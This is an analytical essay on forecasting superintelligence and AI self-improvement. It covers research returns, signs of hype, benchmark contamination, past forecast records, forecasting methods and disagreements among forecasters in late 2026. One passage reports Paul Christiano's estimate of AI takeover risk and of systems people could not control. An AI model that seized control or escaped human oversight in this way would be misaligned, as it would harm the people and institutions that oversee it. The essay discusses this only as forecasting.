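Tadepalli says Google DeepMind's published results on research automation look closer to OpenAI's than to METR's picture of Anthropic. He had stopped considering Google DeepMind a serious competitor because he believed Anthropic and OpenAI had better internal models that would keep them ahead. Then two new Google models, Gemini Carbon and Gemini Neon, did very well on benchmarks. He infers from this that AI's help with research does not yet determine which laboratory leads. That is a reasonable inference about the past year, but it doesn't show that Anthropic's own acceleration is small, because a laboratory can catch up by spending more or by learning what worked elsewhere.

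### Falling returns to research

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that self-improvement would slow down because good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. One of his examples comes from economists who studied Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. They found that keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Thorstad sees no reason to think AI researchers would avoid the same problem.

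Returns to research probably would fall, but the definition of r already accounts for that, and falling returns do not by themselves make r less than 1. Over the roughly four decades the economists studied, research effort rose 18-fold, or about 4.2 doublings, while transistor counts doubled about 20 times. That gives chips an r of nearly 5, far above the threshold, even though each doubling took more work than the one before. The figure for AI could be much lower. The chip figure also makes research look more productive than it was, because chipmakers had ever more expensive factories as well as more researchers. Thorstad's example shows that research gets harder, which nobody in this debate denies, but it does not show that research gets harder too fast for self-improvement to keep up.

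Another of his arguments is harder to answer. In fields such as chess and weather forecasting, he notes, exponential growth in computing power has produced only steady, roughly linear gains in performance. If the same holds for AI in general, a thousandfold gain in efficiency might add ten equal steps of ability, one for each doubling. Users could then experience an explosion in efficiency as brisk progress. Nobody knows how large each step would be, because there is no scale on which equal intervals represent equal amounts of intelligence. A few steps might take AI far beyond every expert, or only a little past the best ones.

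### Would better AI research improve everything else?

Dwarkesh Patel doubted in 2025 that AGI was close, because models could not learn on the job, but he now expects superintelligence by 2030. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still agrees that models are worse than people at almost everything. He thinks AI research is an exception because much of it can be checked. In his view, a system that excelled at AI research could compress all the progress between GPT-3 and GPT-6 into a year, and its successors would be good at other jobs too.

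This directly addresses the gap that Tadepalli identified between SAR and TED-AI, but it depends on having measures that reflect general ability and that AI can work to improve. Cindy Wu, a critic to whom Patel replies, thinks he has skipped the hard part, in which somebody has to turn a vague goal into a score that a model can't cheat, collect the data, and build the training environments behind it. She calls this most of the work of making AGI.

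Patel offers several measures that do not depend on any particular method. They include the loss on text that developers have kept out of training and how quickly a system masters a video game it has never seen. A more unusual one is whether an AI trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity. He adds that advances in learning methods have usually spread beyond the problems researchers designed them for. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, began as a way to translate text but also proved good at generating images. Researchers developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programs, and the method then helped with other tasks.

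The history partly supports his view. Training in reasoning raised scores on many kinds of task, and the best agents' success on freelance projects grew quickly in 2026. But the doubled pace METR reported applies only to well-specified tasks, and Ramez Naam's comparison of published time horizons with company data gives a reason to doubt broader claims. If AI research improves whatever AI researchers can measure, the gap Naam found between benchmarks and real work could grow.

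Patel's reply on data is more original. He studied why pretraining improved with Jerry Han, and concludes that the main gains in public text collections came from better filtering and better synthetic text. Both require expertise only in machine learning, so an AI with that expertise could presumably do them too. This argument works for pretraining, where the raw text already exists, but is less convincing for skills that people seldom write down. If nobody recorded how a good manager handled a dispute, filtering can't supply that record, though an AI that learned from far fewer examples would need far fewer records.

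He says GPT-6 can solve famous open problems in mathematics but can't be his video editor. Video editing would make a fair test of his view. If he is right, some later model will be able to do that job mainly because AI research got better, without professional editors having spent years teaching it.

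## Hype and the record of past forecasts

Many critics regard the whole prediction of superintelligence as hype, so they never examine its separate premises. Hype is a claim that goes beyond its evidence and that someone makes or spreads out of self-interest. A self-interested claim can still have good evidence behind it. A drug company profits from saying that its drug works, for example, but a well-run trial may show that it does. A prediction can also come true later than promised. Whether such a prediction was hype depends on what its maker knew at the time and stood to gain.

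*Against credulous AI hype*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends reading model announcements as advertising, since each new model costs a company billions of dollars and may attract billions more in investment. That incentive is a good reason to wait for outside tests. But an advertisement can be accurate, so critics still have to compare its claims with the evidence.

### Signs of hype

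Undefined terms make a prediction hard to refute. Elon Musk answered "Next year" when asked in May 2024 how long it would be until AGI, according to Intelligibberish's *The Prediction Reckoning* (2026). He could have defended that prediction after almost any outcome by choosing a definition of AGI to fit. *2025 in AI predictions* says that "AGI" is becoming less useful as a term, so it is more important to predict observable things.

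Companies can also choose which benchmark results to publish. Suppose two equally good models take 20 tests, and chance decides which scores higher on each. Each model will win about 10, so either company can appear to be ahead by publishing only its wins.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI had matched superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests) on its test ForecastBench. Some of the test's questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters are given the current market price with each of these. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) compared forecasters' scores on these questions with that of the market price. Among the forecasters with enough settled questions, 442 did worse than the price, and none reliably did better. A system could match the superforecasters on these questions by copying the price it was given.

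Benchmark contamination occurs when test questions or their answers get into a model's training data. If a model has memorized a fraction c of the questions and can solve a fraction p of the rest, its score is

c + (1 − c)p.

A model that has memorized 20 percent of a test and can solve half of the remainder will score 60 percent. Testers can look for this contamination by writing new questions of the same kind and difficulty. A sharp drop in the model's score on the new questions suggests memorization. Forecasting tests can be contaminated too, because if a researcher asks a model to "predict" something that has already happened, the answer may be in its training data or search results. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites this problem as a reason to doubt several claims that AI has beaten superforecasters, and reports that professionals were still ahead of individual AI systems in live contests.

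Staged demonstrations are harder to detect from outside. In December 2023 Google released a video in which its new Gemini model seemed to chat with someone about a live camera feed. Google later acknowledged that it had given the model still images and written prompts. Slipping dates are another common sign of hype, mainly when the forecaster announces a new date without explaining why the last one was wrong.

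### GPT-5 and the Erdős problems

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, wrote on social media that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation". He marked a problem as open when he personally knew of no solution, and GPT-5 had found published papers that solved these ten. Weil deleted the post.

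GPT-5 was useful because it found papers Bloom hadn't known about. But finding a proof in the literature is much easier than devising one, and Weil's mistake made his company look better. He may well have believed what he wrote. Hype can come from honest people, who check a claim less carefully when they would like it to be true.

A year later, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems, as Todd (2026) recounts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The October 2025 correction was right about GPT-5, but anyone who used it to predict what AI could do in 2026 would have been badly wrong.

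### Herbert Simon and the early predictions

The best evidence for the charge of hype comes from the first decades of AI. *Overly Optimistic AI Predictions* collects the famous examples. In 1957 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 40. In 1965 he wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do", and two years later Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, expected researchers to substantially solve the problem of artificial intelligence within a generation.

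Simon's chess forecast came true later than he predicted, and his forecast about work in general was wrong, since no machine in 1985 came close to fulfilling it. He had seen programs prove theorems in logic and assumed that other abilities would follow, which is the first-step fallacy that Bar-Hillel complained about.

These predictions may not have been typical. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied the history for a foundation that wanted to know how much to discount new forecasts, concluded that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973 and that people often exaggerate even that period's hype by repeating the same few quotations. Later forecasts don't err consistently in one direction. In 2016, 352 AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as writing a high school essay or folding laundry. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares their answers with events and finds them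 too early on six milestones, too late on six others and about right overall. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) summarizes a 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters expected faster progress than occurred.

### The superforecaster tournament

From 2022 onward, most errors were instead underestimates of AI progress. That year the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and specialists to predict events in AI, climate technology, nuclear weapons and other fields. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions to reach their deadlines. One was whether AI would achieve a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Superforecasters gave this a 2.3 percent chance and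 AI specialists 8.6 percent, but it happened in July 2025.

A common way to score such a forecast is the Brier score,

(p − x)²,

where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. The superforecasters scored 0.95 on this question and the specialists 0.84, while someone who said 50 percent would have scored 0.25. Events with a 2.3 percent chance do sometimes happen, so one bad score proves little. But superforecasters also gave low probabilities to the results on three other AI benchmarks (9.3, 7.2 and 20.1 percent). If the four results had been independent, the chance of all of them would have been about 1 in 32,000.

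The four results weren't independent, since better training in reasoning could raise all the scores at once. If the results tended to occur together, the superforecasters' estimates would imply a chance of up to 2.3 percent that all four would happen. That still counts against their view of AI, but the error is closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones.

The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and specialists expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about a thirtieth of what superforecasters had predicted. A general habit of doubting new technology therefore can't explain their low AI forecasts.

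### The LEAP panel and Todd's scoring

In June 2025 the institute began a larger project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It surveys 339 experts each month, including leading computer scientists, economists and staff at AI companies, alongside superforecasters and members of the public (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The panel expected AI to matter a great deal, but most of its forecasts fell far short of the company leaders' predictions.

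Todd joined the panel in August 2025, and in October 2026 he compared its forecasts and his own with what had happened. The table gives his main examples, with some medians from the institute's reports. LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of difficult programming problems.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by end of 2026; median expert: 75% by end of 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
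| LiveCodeBench Pro score | Todd: 23% by end of 2026; panel median: 14% | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Panel medians: 3 to 3.5 hours by end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Share of work done with AI help | Most panelists: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's own forecasts were usually higher than the panel's but were still far too low on both benchmarks. Many people criticized his 2025 essay on AGI for repeating the companies' hype, but he now thinks it underestimated the rate of progress. He gives two reasons. In early 2025 he wasn't sure the faster trend of 2024 would last, so he put his numbers about halfway between the fast and slow trends. He also treated benchmark scores as if they rose in equal steps, but a score that rises from 2 to 4 percent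 may soon rise from 10 to 20.

The largest error concerned mathematics. A December 2024 survey asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. According to Todd, the median answer was about 2054. In October 2026 Todd reported that AI seemed to have solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids, in September. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, came in November. Todd had given only a 7 percent chance that AI would solve such a problem by the end of 2027. LEAP's median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve such a problem by 2040. That forecast looks better, but we can't tell from it how likely the expert thought the event was by 2026.

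### Checking Todd's account

The original surveys support Todd's general conclusion but weaken some of his examples. LEAP asked for FrontierMath scores at the ends of 2025, 2027 and 2030, so his figure for 2026 presumably interpolates between the answers for two of those dates. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) also reports that a revision of the test in June 2026 corrected errors in 42 percent of the problems. When an answer key is wrong, a model loses a point for a correct solution, so part of the later rise may come from better marking, though this can't explain most of the gap between 32 and 94 percent.

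Todd says that models had reached the panel's three-hour time horizon by April, but the published record was still 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. This was slightly below the forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 from superforecasters. But both groups had expected the record to slightly more than double in eight months, and almost all of that increase had already happened.

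"Almost everyone" in Todd's title is also too strong, because some groups did well. The website AI Digest surveyed 421 people at the start of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes them as mostly junior AI professionals, half of whom expected machines to surpass human workers at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7 percent. Their forecasts were too low on a cybersecurity test (62 percent, against a result of 82 percent) and too high on SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair (88 percent, against a result of 80.9 percent).

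The FrontierMath forecast was nearly perfect partly because of when the survey took place. OpenAI's o3 scored 24 percent while the survey was open. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that this score was already higher than the median that earlier respondents had predicted for a year later. People who responded after the result raised the median.

Other forecasters expected too much. Fifteen people on Metaculus had a median forecast of 65.7 percent for the best FrontierMath score by the end of 2025 (*What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*, 2024). In mid-2025, traders in a small online market, *By when will AI score >= 80% on FrontierMath*, put the chance of reaching 80 percent by the end of 2026 at about 57 percent. So superforecasters, academics and the public commonly underestimated AI, but the forecasts of people who followed AI benchmarks closely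 were sometimes right and sometimes too high.

### Where the optimists erred

Company leaders tended to be right about the direction of progress but expected it too soon. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. Six months later it was not, at least across the software industry, though he had not made entirely clear whose code he meant. Todd suggests as a rule of thumb that what a company leader predicts in six months will happen in 6 to 18. By that rule, leaders' predictions take up to three times as long as stated, compared with four times for Simon's prediction about chess.

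The boldest predictions did worse. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the most prominent public forecasts, and by September 2026 only one of the five it had settled was a success, the Olympiad gold medal. It graded the other four as misses: Amodei's claim about code, Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Altman's that agents would join the workforce that year, and an older one by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton that radiologists would soon be obsolete.

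The most detailed optimistic forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It describes AI taking over programming and then AI research, and reaching superintelligence during 2027. Because the scenario gives dated numbers, the project can calculate how fast real progress is by comparison. If an advance takes eight months instead of the six in the scenario, the pace is 6/8, or 75 percent.

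AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put the overall pace of progress in February at about 65 percent of the scenario's. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. The scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified rising from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5 percent, about a fifth of the predicted gain. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who wrote the assessment, raised the overall figure to about 75 percent in July. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a range of 70 to 90 percent.

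The forecasters graded their own work, and the result depends on the method. In February, averaging the 15 predictions individually would have given 75 percent instead of 65. The project averaged by category first because nearly half of the predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. The grade for time horizons depended on correcting a mistake in the project's published graph. Progress was at 66 percent of the pace shown on the faulty graph, but at 104 percent of the pace implied by the underlying model. The project disclosed all of this.

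By November the comparison had changed again. According to Lifland and colleagues, if METR is right about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, that speed-up is five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*, and it is the measure the scenario's authors care about most. On most other measures, progress so far has been somewhat slower than *AI 2027* forecast.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 forecasts also have a mixed record. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* marks him wrong for expecting secret algorithms to give American companies a lasting lead, since the best Chinese open models were only three to six months behind.

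### Jobs and growth

Most forecasters, Todd included, expected AI to have little effect on employment or economic output by now, and they were right. In *Closing the AI Hype Gap*, Hamel and Zanini (2026) argue that predictions of mass unemployment are hype. They cite a review by the International Center for Law and Economics, which concluded that most datasets show little evidence that AI has caused job losses or lowered wages across the economy. The review's finding is good evidence against forecasts of large job losses by 2026, but weaker evidence about what AI can do, since adoption lags behind capability.

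Murphy and colleagues cite an estimate by the economist Jason Furman that the AI boom accounted for roughly half of US economic growth in the first half of 2025. That growth came largely from spending on equipment and software, so it doesn't show that AI had made the rest of the economy more productive. Murphy and colleagues also mention some evidence that companies were hiring fewer young people in the occupations most exposed to AI, a change that economy-wide totals could easily hide.

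### How the choice of forecasts can mislead

The AI Forecast Ledger's success rate is 20 percent. The State of AI Report, an annual review that ends with about ten predictions for the next year, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among its 69 graded forecasts. Its success rate is 57 percent if partial hits get half credit. Todd finds that most forecasters expected too little. All three can be right because they scored different things. A list of the most publicized predictions will contain many extreme ones, since moderate predictions seldom attract attention.

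Scoring forecasts before their deadlines creates a less obvious bias. Suppose forecasters correctly give each of 100 unrelated events a 50 percent chance of happening within four years, and an event that hasn't happened yet has the same chance of happening in each year. After one year, about 16 will have happened. A reviewer who scores only the settled questions will count those 16 events and no failures, because an event can't fail to happen within four years until the four years are over. The forecasters' probabilities will therefore seem too low.

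Some of Todd's examples have this bias. If companies pass a December revenue forecast in July, the forecast is already too low, but one that is too high can't be marked wrong until December. Todd says his own forecast of $225 billion in revenue may prove too high. The tournament and the AI Digest survey avoid the bias because their reviewers waited for the deadlines. The FrontierMath result is too far from the forecasts for the bias to explain it.

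On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best 50 percent time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a range of 15 to 40. Weeks later, METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra wrote that her forecasts for software already felt much too conservative. By November, METR's figure for the best public models had reached 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, so her January estimate now looks quite good and her correction looks premature.

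Even a careful survey can be misreported. The Forecasting Research Institute first said that LEAP's experts saw a 23 percent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but the survey had asked them what share of the panel would choose that description in 2030. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate should still have answered 25 percent if they expected a quarter of the panel to call it rapid. After readers pointed this out, the institute reworded its report, according to the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* includes a further complaint that even the "slow" scenario described very capable AI, which may have led people to give higher numbers for the others. Nobody gained much from the error, so it was a misstatement rather than hype.

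### What a good record says about superintelligence

Someone who predicts benchmark scores well understands the pace of progress on those benchmarks, but may know no more than anyone else about whether it leads to superintelligence. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 were no more accurate about 2025 than people who expected this later. According to Epoch AI, Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who expects machines to take decades to surpass human workers, agree on the next year's scores but disagree about what the scores mean.

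Similarly, participants' accuracy on the short-term questions in the 2022 tournament had almost no correlation with their views on the dangers of the rest of the century. Individual forecasters were also no more accurate than a simple formula that extended the existing trend. This somewhat supports projecting trends a few years ahead, although many of the questions were about things that change slowly, and the formula cannot show whether an ability is missing.

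Since 2022, the respected forecasters who discounted AI most heavily have made some of the largest errors. Their record refutes one argument against superintelligence, that today's forecasts must be exaggerated because people always exaggerate AI progress. Assuming that AI will always beat expectations would be just as careless, because forecasters learn from their mistakes. Todd says his forecasts became more accurate after he corrected his two errors at the end of 2025.

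## How forecasters weigh the evidence and why they disagree

Nobody has built a superintelligence, so no forecaster has a record of predicting one. Forecasters instead use indirect methods and combine the results by judgment. In November 2026, two researchers who knew much the same evidence estimated the chance that AI would surpass every human expert before 2029. One said about 20 percent and the other said more than 50 percent, mainly because they disagree about one premise.

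### Five methods

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, review the main methods for the research organization RAND. (Language models drafted most of the text, and the researchers checked and revised it.)

Trend projection needs few assumptions, but it can't predict breakthroughs or plateaus, and the forecaster has to decide which point on the line corresponds to the event. In August, Lifland and colleagues listed this second problem among the "huge weaknesses" of their method. They had used METR's time horizons to predict an automated coder, an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. They didn't know what horizon such an AI would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They therefore added a projection of how much AI speeds programmers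 up, in which the speed-up factor minus 1 keeps doubling, so a factor of 1.5 becomes 2, then 3, then 5.

An explicit model turns assumptions into equations, so critics can see what the forecast depends on. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra used the human brain to estimate how much computing power AGI might need, projected when developers would have it, and got a median date of about 2050. Later analysts put newer trends into such models and got about 2030. Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by orders of magnitude. A thousandfold difference moves the date by about five years if training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, but by 17 years if it grows 1.5-fold. It is also uncertain whether an AI with as much computing power as a brain would be as capable.

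Expert surveys draw on people who know the technology, but the answers depend heavily on the wording. Sarma and colleagues, for example, use the same term, "high-level machine intelligence," for machines that outperform humans at every task and, elsewhere, for machines that do most jobs as well as a typical person. The median date for this milestone moved from 2060 to 2047 between two surveys a year apart. A median also doesn't show how much experts disagree. When asked how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, a quarter of the LEAP panel gave 81 percent and another quarter gave only 30 percent.

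Prediction markets and forecasting sites react faster. The median date for AGI on Metaculus moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, although the question's criteria are easier to meet than many definitions of AGI. Markets work badly for distant events because traders' money is tied up until the question closes. If traders can earn 5 percent a year elsewhere, a contract certain to pay $1 in 14 years is worth only about 51 cents today. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, also complains that markets cover few questions and that people exploit technicalities in the rules. He reports that specialized AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on ordinary questions. It is less clear how well they handle conditional questions, such as what would happen to AI progress if governments restricted it.

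A base rate is how often something happened in similar past cases. It guards against treating every new technology as an exception, but it depends on which cases the forecaster chooses. American factories took two to four decades to turn electricity into productivity gains across the sector, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. A forecaster who starts from the failed AI predictions of the 1960s will expect delays, while one who starts from the benchmark forecasts of 2022 will expect progress to come sooner than predicted. Base rates work better for a single premise, such as how often a long technological trend breaks, than for superintelligence as a whole.

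According to Sarma and colleagues, surveys, markets and computing-power models have all moved toward earlier dates, and their agreement makes the evidence stronger. The agreement probably adds less than they suggest, because the methods aren't independent. Survey respondents read the trend charts, modelers use them as inputs, and traders read both the surveys and the models. Companies' spending is also a kind of forecast, but the biggest spenders often make the boldest predictions and may be spending mainly to keep up with competitors.

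### Illustration: multiplying four premises

Suppose a forecaster breaks a prediction into four premises, with these invented probabilities.

1. AI keeps improving at research tasks with checkable results through 2028 (90 percent).
2. If so, AI takes over nearly all AI research (80 percent).
3. If both hold, progress becomes much faster (70 percent).
4. If all three hold, the faster research produces AI that surpasses every human expert before 2030 (60 percent).

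The chance that all four hold is

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 ≈ 0.30.

Multiplying the four figures is valid because each one assumes that the earlier premises hold. If the forecaster had estimated each premise separately, multiplying would treat the premises as independent. They probably aren't, since a discovery that made learning more efficient would make all four more likely.

For example, there could be two equally likely worlds. In the first, present methods are very powerful, and the four premises have chances of 100, 100, 95 and 90 percent. In the second, the chances are 80, 60, 45 and 30 percent. The premises' average chances are still 90, 80, 70 and 60 percent, but the chance that all four hold is about 86 percent in the first world and 6 percent in the second, which averages to 46 percent.

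The separate figures are consistent with any chance from 0 to 60 percent that all four premises hold. The upper limit is 60 percent because the premises can't all hold more often than the least likely one does. The lower limit is 0 because their chances of failing are 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent, which add up to 100, so if no two ever failed together, one of them would always fail.

Leaving out other routes also makes the result too low. If AI never took over research, people using AI as an assistant might still find what was missing. Let q be the chance that superintelligence arrives by 2030 in some other way when this argument fails. The full probability is

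0.30 + 0.70q,

which is 44 percent if q is 20 percent. Someone who reports 30 percent as the chance of superintelligence has assumed, perhaps without noticing, that q is zero.

### Illustration: revising a belief

Bayes' rule shows how far a new observation should move a belief. It is easiest to apply in odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if true ÷ chance of the evidence if false).

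Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20 percent chance that superintelligence is near, or odds of 1 to 4. Then a laboratory reports a result that would have a 60 percent chance of appearing if superintelligence were near and a 30 percent chance if it weren't. The result is twice as likely in the first case, so the odds double to 2 to 4 and the probability rises to 33 percent.

Three such results would raise it to 67 percent, but only if they were separate pieces of evidence. A reader in November 2026 could easily have counted METR's assessment of Anthropic, the AI Futures Project's new forecast and Dwarkesh Patel's essay on superintelligence as three. The forecast relied on METR's assessment more than on any other source, and the essay cites that assessment too, so the reader would have counted some of the same evidence three times.

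### The forecasts of November 2026

Four of that month's best-known forecasts concern similar events, but their deadlines and conditions differ.

| Forecaster | Event | Deadline | Stated chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | An intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert | Before 2029 | Above 50% |
| Ege Erdil | The same | Before 2029 | About 20% |
| Paul Christiano | Superintelligence, if development does not slow | Within a year | About one in three |
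| Dwarkesh Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 | Expects it |

The famous version of Christiano's forecast is stronger than the one he gave. Patel (2026) summarizes it in *Paul Christiano* as a one-in-three chance of a superintelligence "powerful enough to overthrow the government". In the interview, Christiano describes systems "much better than humans at almost everything", which people would have little chance of competing with or controlling. He puts the risk of an AI takeover within a year at closer to 10 percent than to 1, and says it would be significantly higher if developers raced ahead.

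If the chance of superintelligence stayed the same each month, Christiano's forecast of one in three within a year would imply nearly 60 percent by the end of 2028, which is close to Kokotajlo's forecast. Erdil's 20 percent would imply only about 10 percent a year. The comparison is rough, partly because the monthly chance would presumably change as AI improved.

Christiano's condition also matters. If he thought there was a 30 percent chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent superintelligence within the year, his unconditional forecast would be about 23 percent. Estimating that chance requires predicting politics. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) argues that the people with the best records of predicting AI's technical progress have done worse on politics, economics and culture.

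In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) says that the year's mathematics did much to change his mind about when superintelligence will arrive. He uses the word for AI that equals the best experts, which is roughly what the AI Futures Project calls TED-AI. Earlier in 2026, he would have said it was most of a decade away. AI systems had solved hundreds of important mathematical problems by searching persistently and combining ideas from neighboring fields, and one solved a Millennium Prize Problem in 88 hours. He thinks AI research rewards the same strengths, because developers mostly want to know whether a new recipe trains a better model and rarely need a theory of why it does.

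His example is the transformer, introduced in 2017. Researchers already knew about attention, its central component, and one AI researcher thinks somebody could have put the pieces together two years earlier. A tireless AI might find many such overlooked combinations. But the example was picked in hindsight, which leaves out the combinations that looked just as promising and failed. Testing them takes chips, whereas a proof checker can reject a bad proof with little computation.

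Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem without that ability. This is a good answer if progress in AI requires only solving problems that people have already posed, but mathematics is a less reliable guide if progress also requires posing the right problems.

### Where Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree

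The gap between 20 and 50 percent is only a factor of four in odds, from 1 to 4 up to 1 to 1, so it need not reflect a clash of worldviews. Two independent pieces of evidence like the one in the illustration would close it. Patel interviewed both men expecting a debate, but found that they agreed on more than he had thought, including that society needs a plan for either outcome (Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*).

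Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, traces the disagreement to the odds of a software-only singularity, in which AI keeps speeding up AI research long enough to fit perhaps ten years of progress into six months, even though the supply of chips and outside data stays roughly fixed. He gives this a 10 to 20 percent chance over the next three years because he thinks the evidence is too weak to support more. He says Kokotajlo gives it over 50 percent.

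Kokotajlo thinks AI is slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, though it might take until 2028 or 2029. He thinks progress will then probably speed up a great deal. As it does, he expects AI to fairly quickly overcome today's limitations, such as needing far more data than people do, and become able to learn from all sorts of experience.

A hypothetical example shows how much the later steps matter. Suppose Kokotajlo and Erdil both gave a 70 percent chance that AI will automate AI research in time. Kokotajlo would need to give the remaining steps about a 75 percent chance to reach a total just above 50 percent. Erdil would need to give them about 29 percent to reach 20 percent. They could agree completely about how good AI is at research today and still reach totals this different.

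Forecasters disagree mainly about the fifth of the argument's five premises. Kokotajlo thinks AI research by AI can get past the limits on chips and data, while Erdil doubts that the feedback loop would last long enough. Their dispute also affects the fourth premise. Kokotajlo accepts that present systems lack something important, but expects automated research to supply it. If the feedback loop soon stops, a missing capability such as data efficiency becomes a much more serious obstacle.

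Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. This is consistent with his 20 percent chance of an explosion soon, since he can expect a long wait if it doesn't happen. Reporting only his median would leave out the early explosion that both he and Kokotajlo consider possible.

### When a forecast should change

An observation should change a forecast only if it was more likely under one view than another, however impressive it is. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) compared the year's progress with the very fast progress he had thought possible, which might have meant time horizons of eight hours by August 2025. Horizons were doubling about every 135 days, faster than the historical 210 days, but without any very large jumps. Greenblatt therefore had evidence against an extreme acceleration, while someone who had expected the old trend would have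 had evidence that progress was accelerating.

A good forecaster can't expect, on average, to end up with a higher probability than the present one. In the earlier illustration, the laboratory's result had a 36 percent chance of appearing. It would raise the probability to 33 percent, while its absence would lower it to 12.5, and

0.36 × 33.3% + 0.64 × 12.5% = 20%.

Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. The property limits how often forecasters should expect to change their minds. Someone whose estimate is 20 percent should see at most a 40 percent chance that it will ever reach 50 percent, because a higher chance would mean the current estimate is too low.

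But a long run of changes in one direction isn't always a mistake. Pruss (2023) uses the example of a cable installer who is equally likely to come in the morning or the afternoon. Each minute of the morning that passes without a visit makes the afternoon more likely, and a visit before noon would cancel all those increases at once. Similarly, suppose a forecaster's 20 percent for superintelligence before 2029 consists of 10 percent for 2027 and 10 percent for 2028. If it doesn't arrive in 2027, the forecast should fall to 10 out of 90, or 11 percent, even if the argument behind it is still sound.

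*The diachronic Bayesian* (2025) describes how to test a forecaster's changing beliefs by betting against them. If an outsider could reliably profit by buying at the forecaster's price today and selling at the forecaster's price next year, the forecaster has been updating too slowly.

By that test, many people's AI forecasts since 2022 have erred mostly in one direction. Todd found that experts, superforecasters and the public mostly expected too little, and the dates in surveys and on Metaculus moved earlier by far more than the passage of time would explain. However, the pattern could come from a single surprise about training in reasoning that affected everyone, rather than from repeated failures to learn. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thinks that many of November's updates were late, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their pace of research. He also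 worries that some people have now updated too far. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50 percent, lower than the AI Futures Project does.

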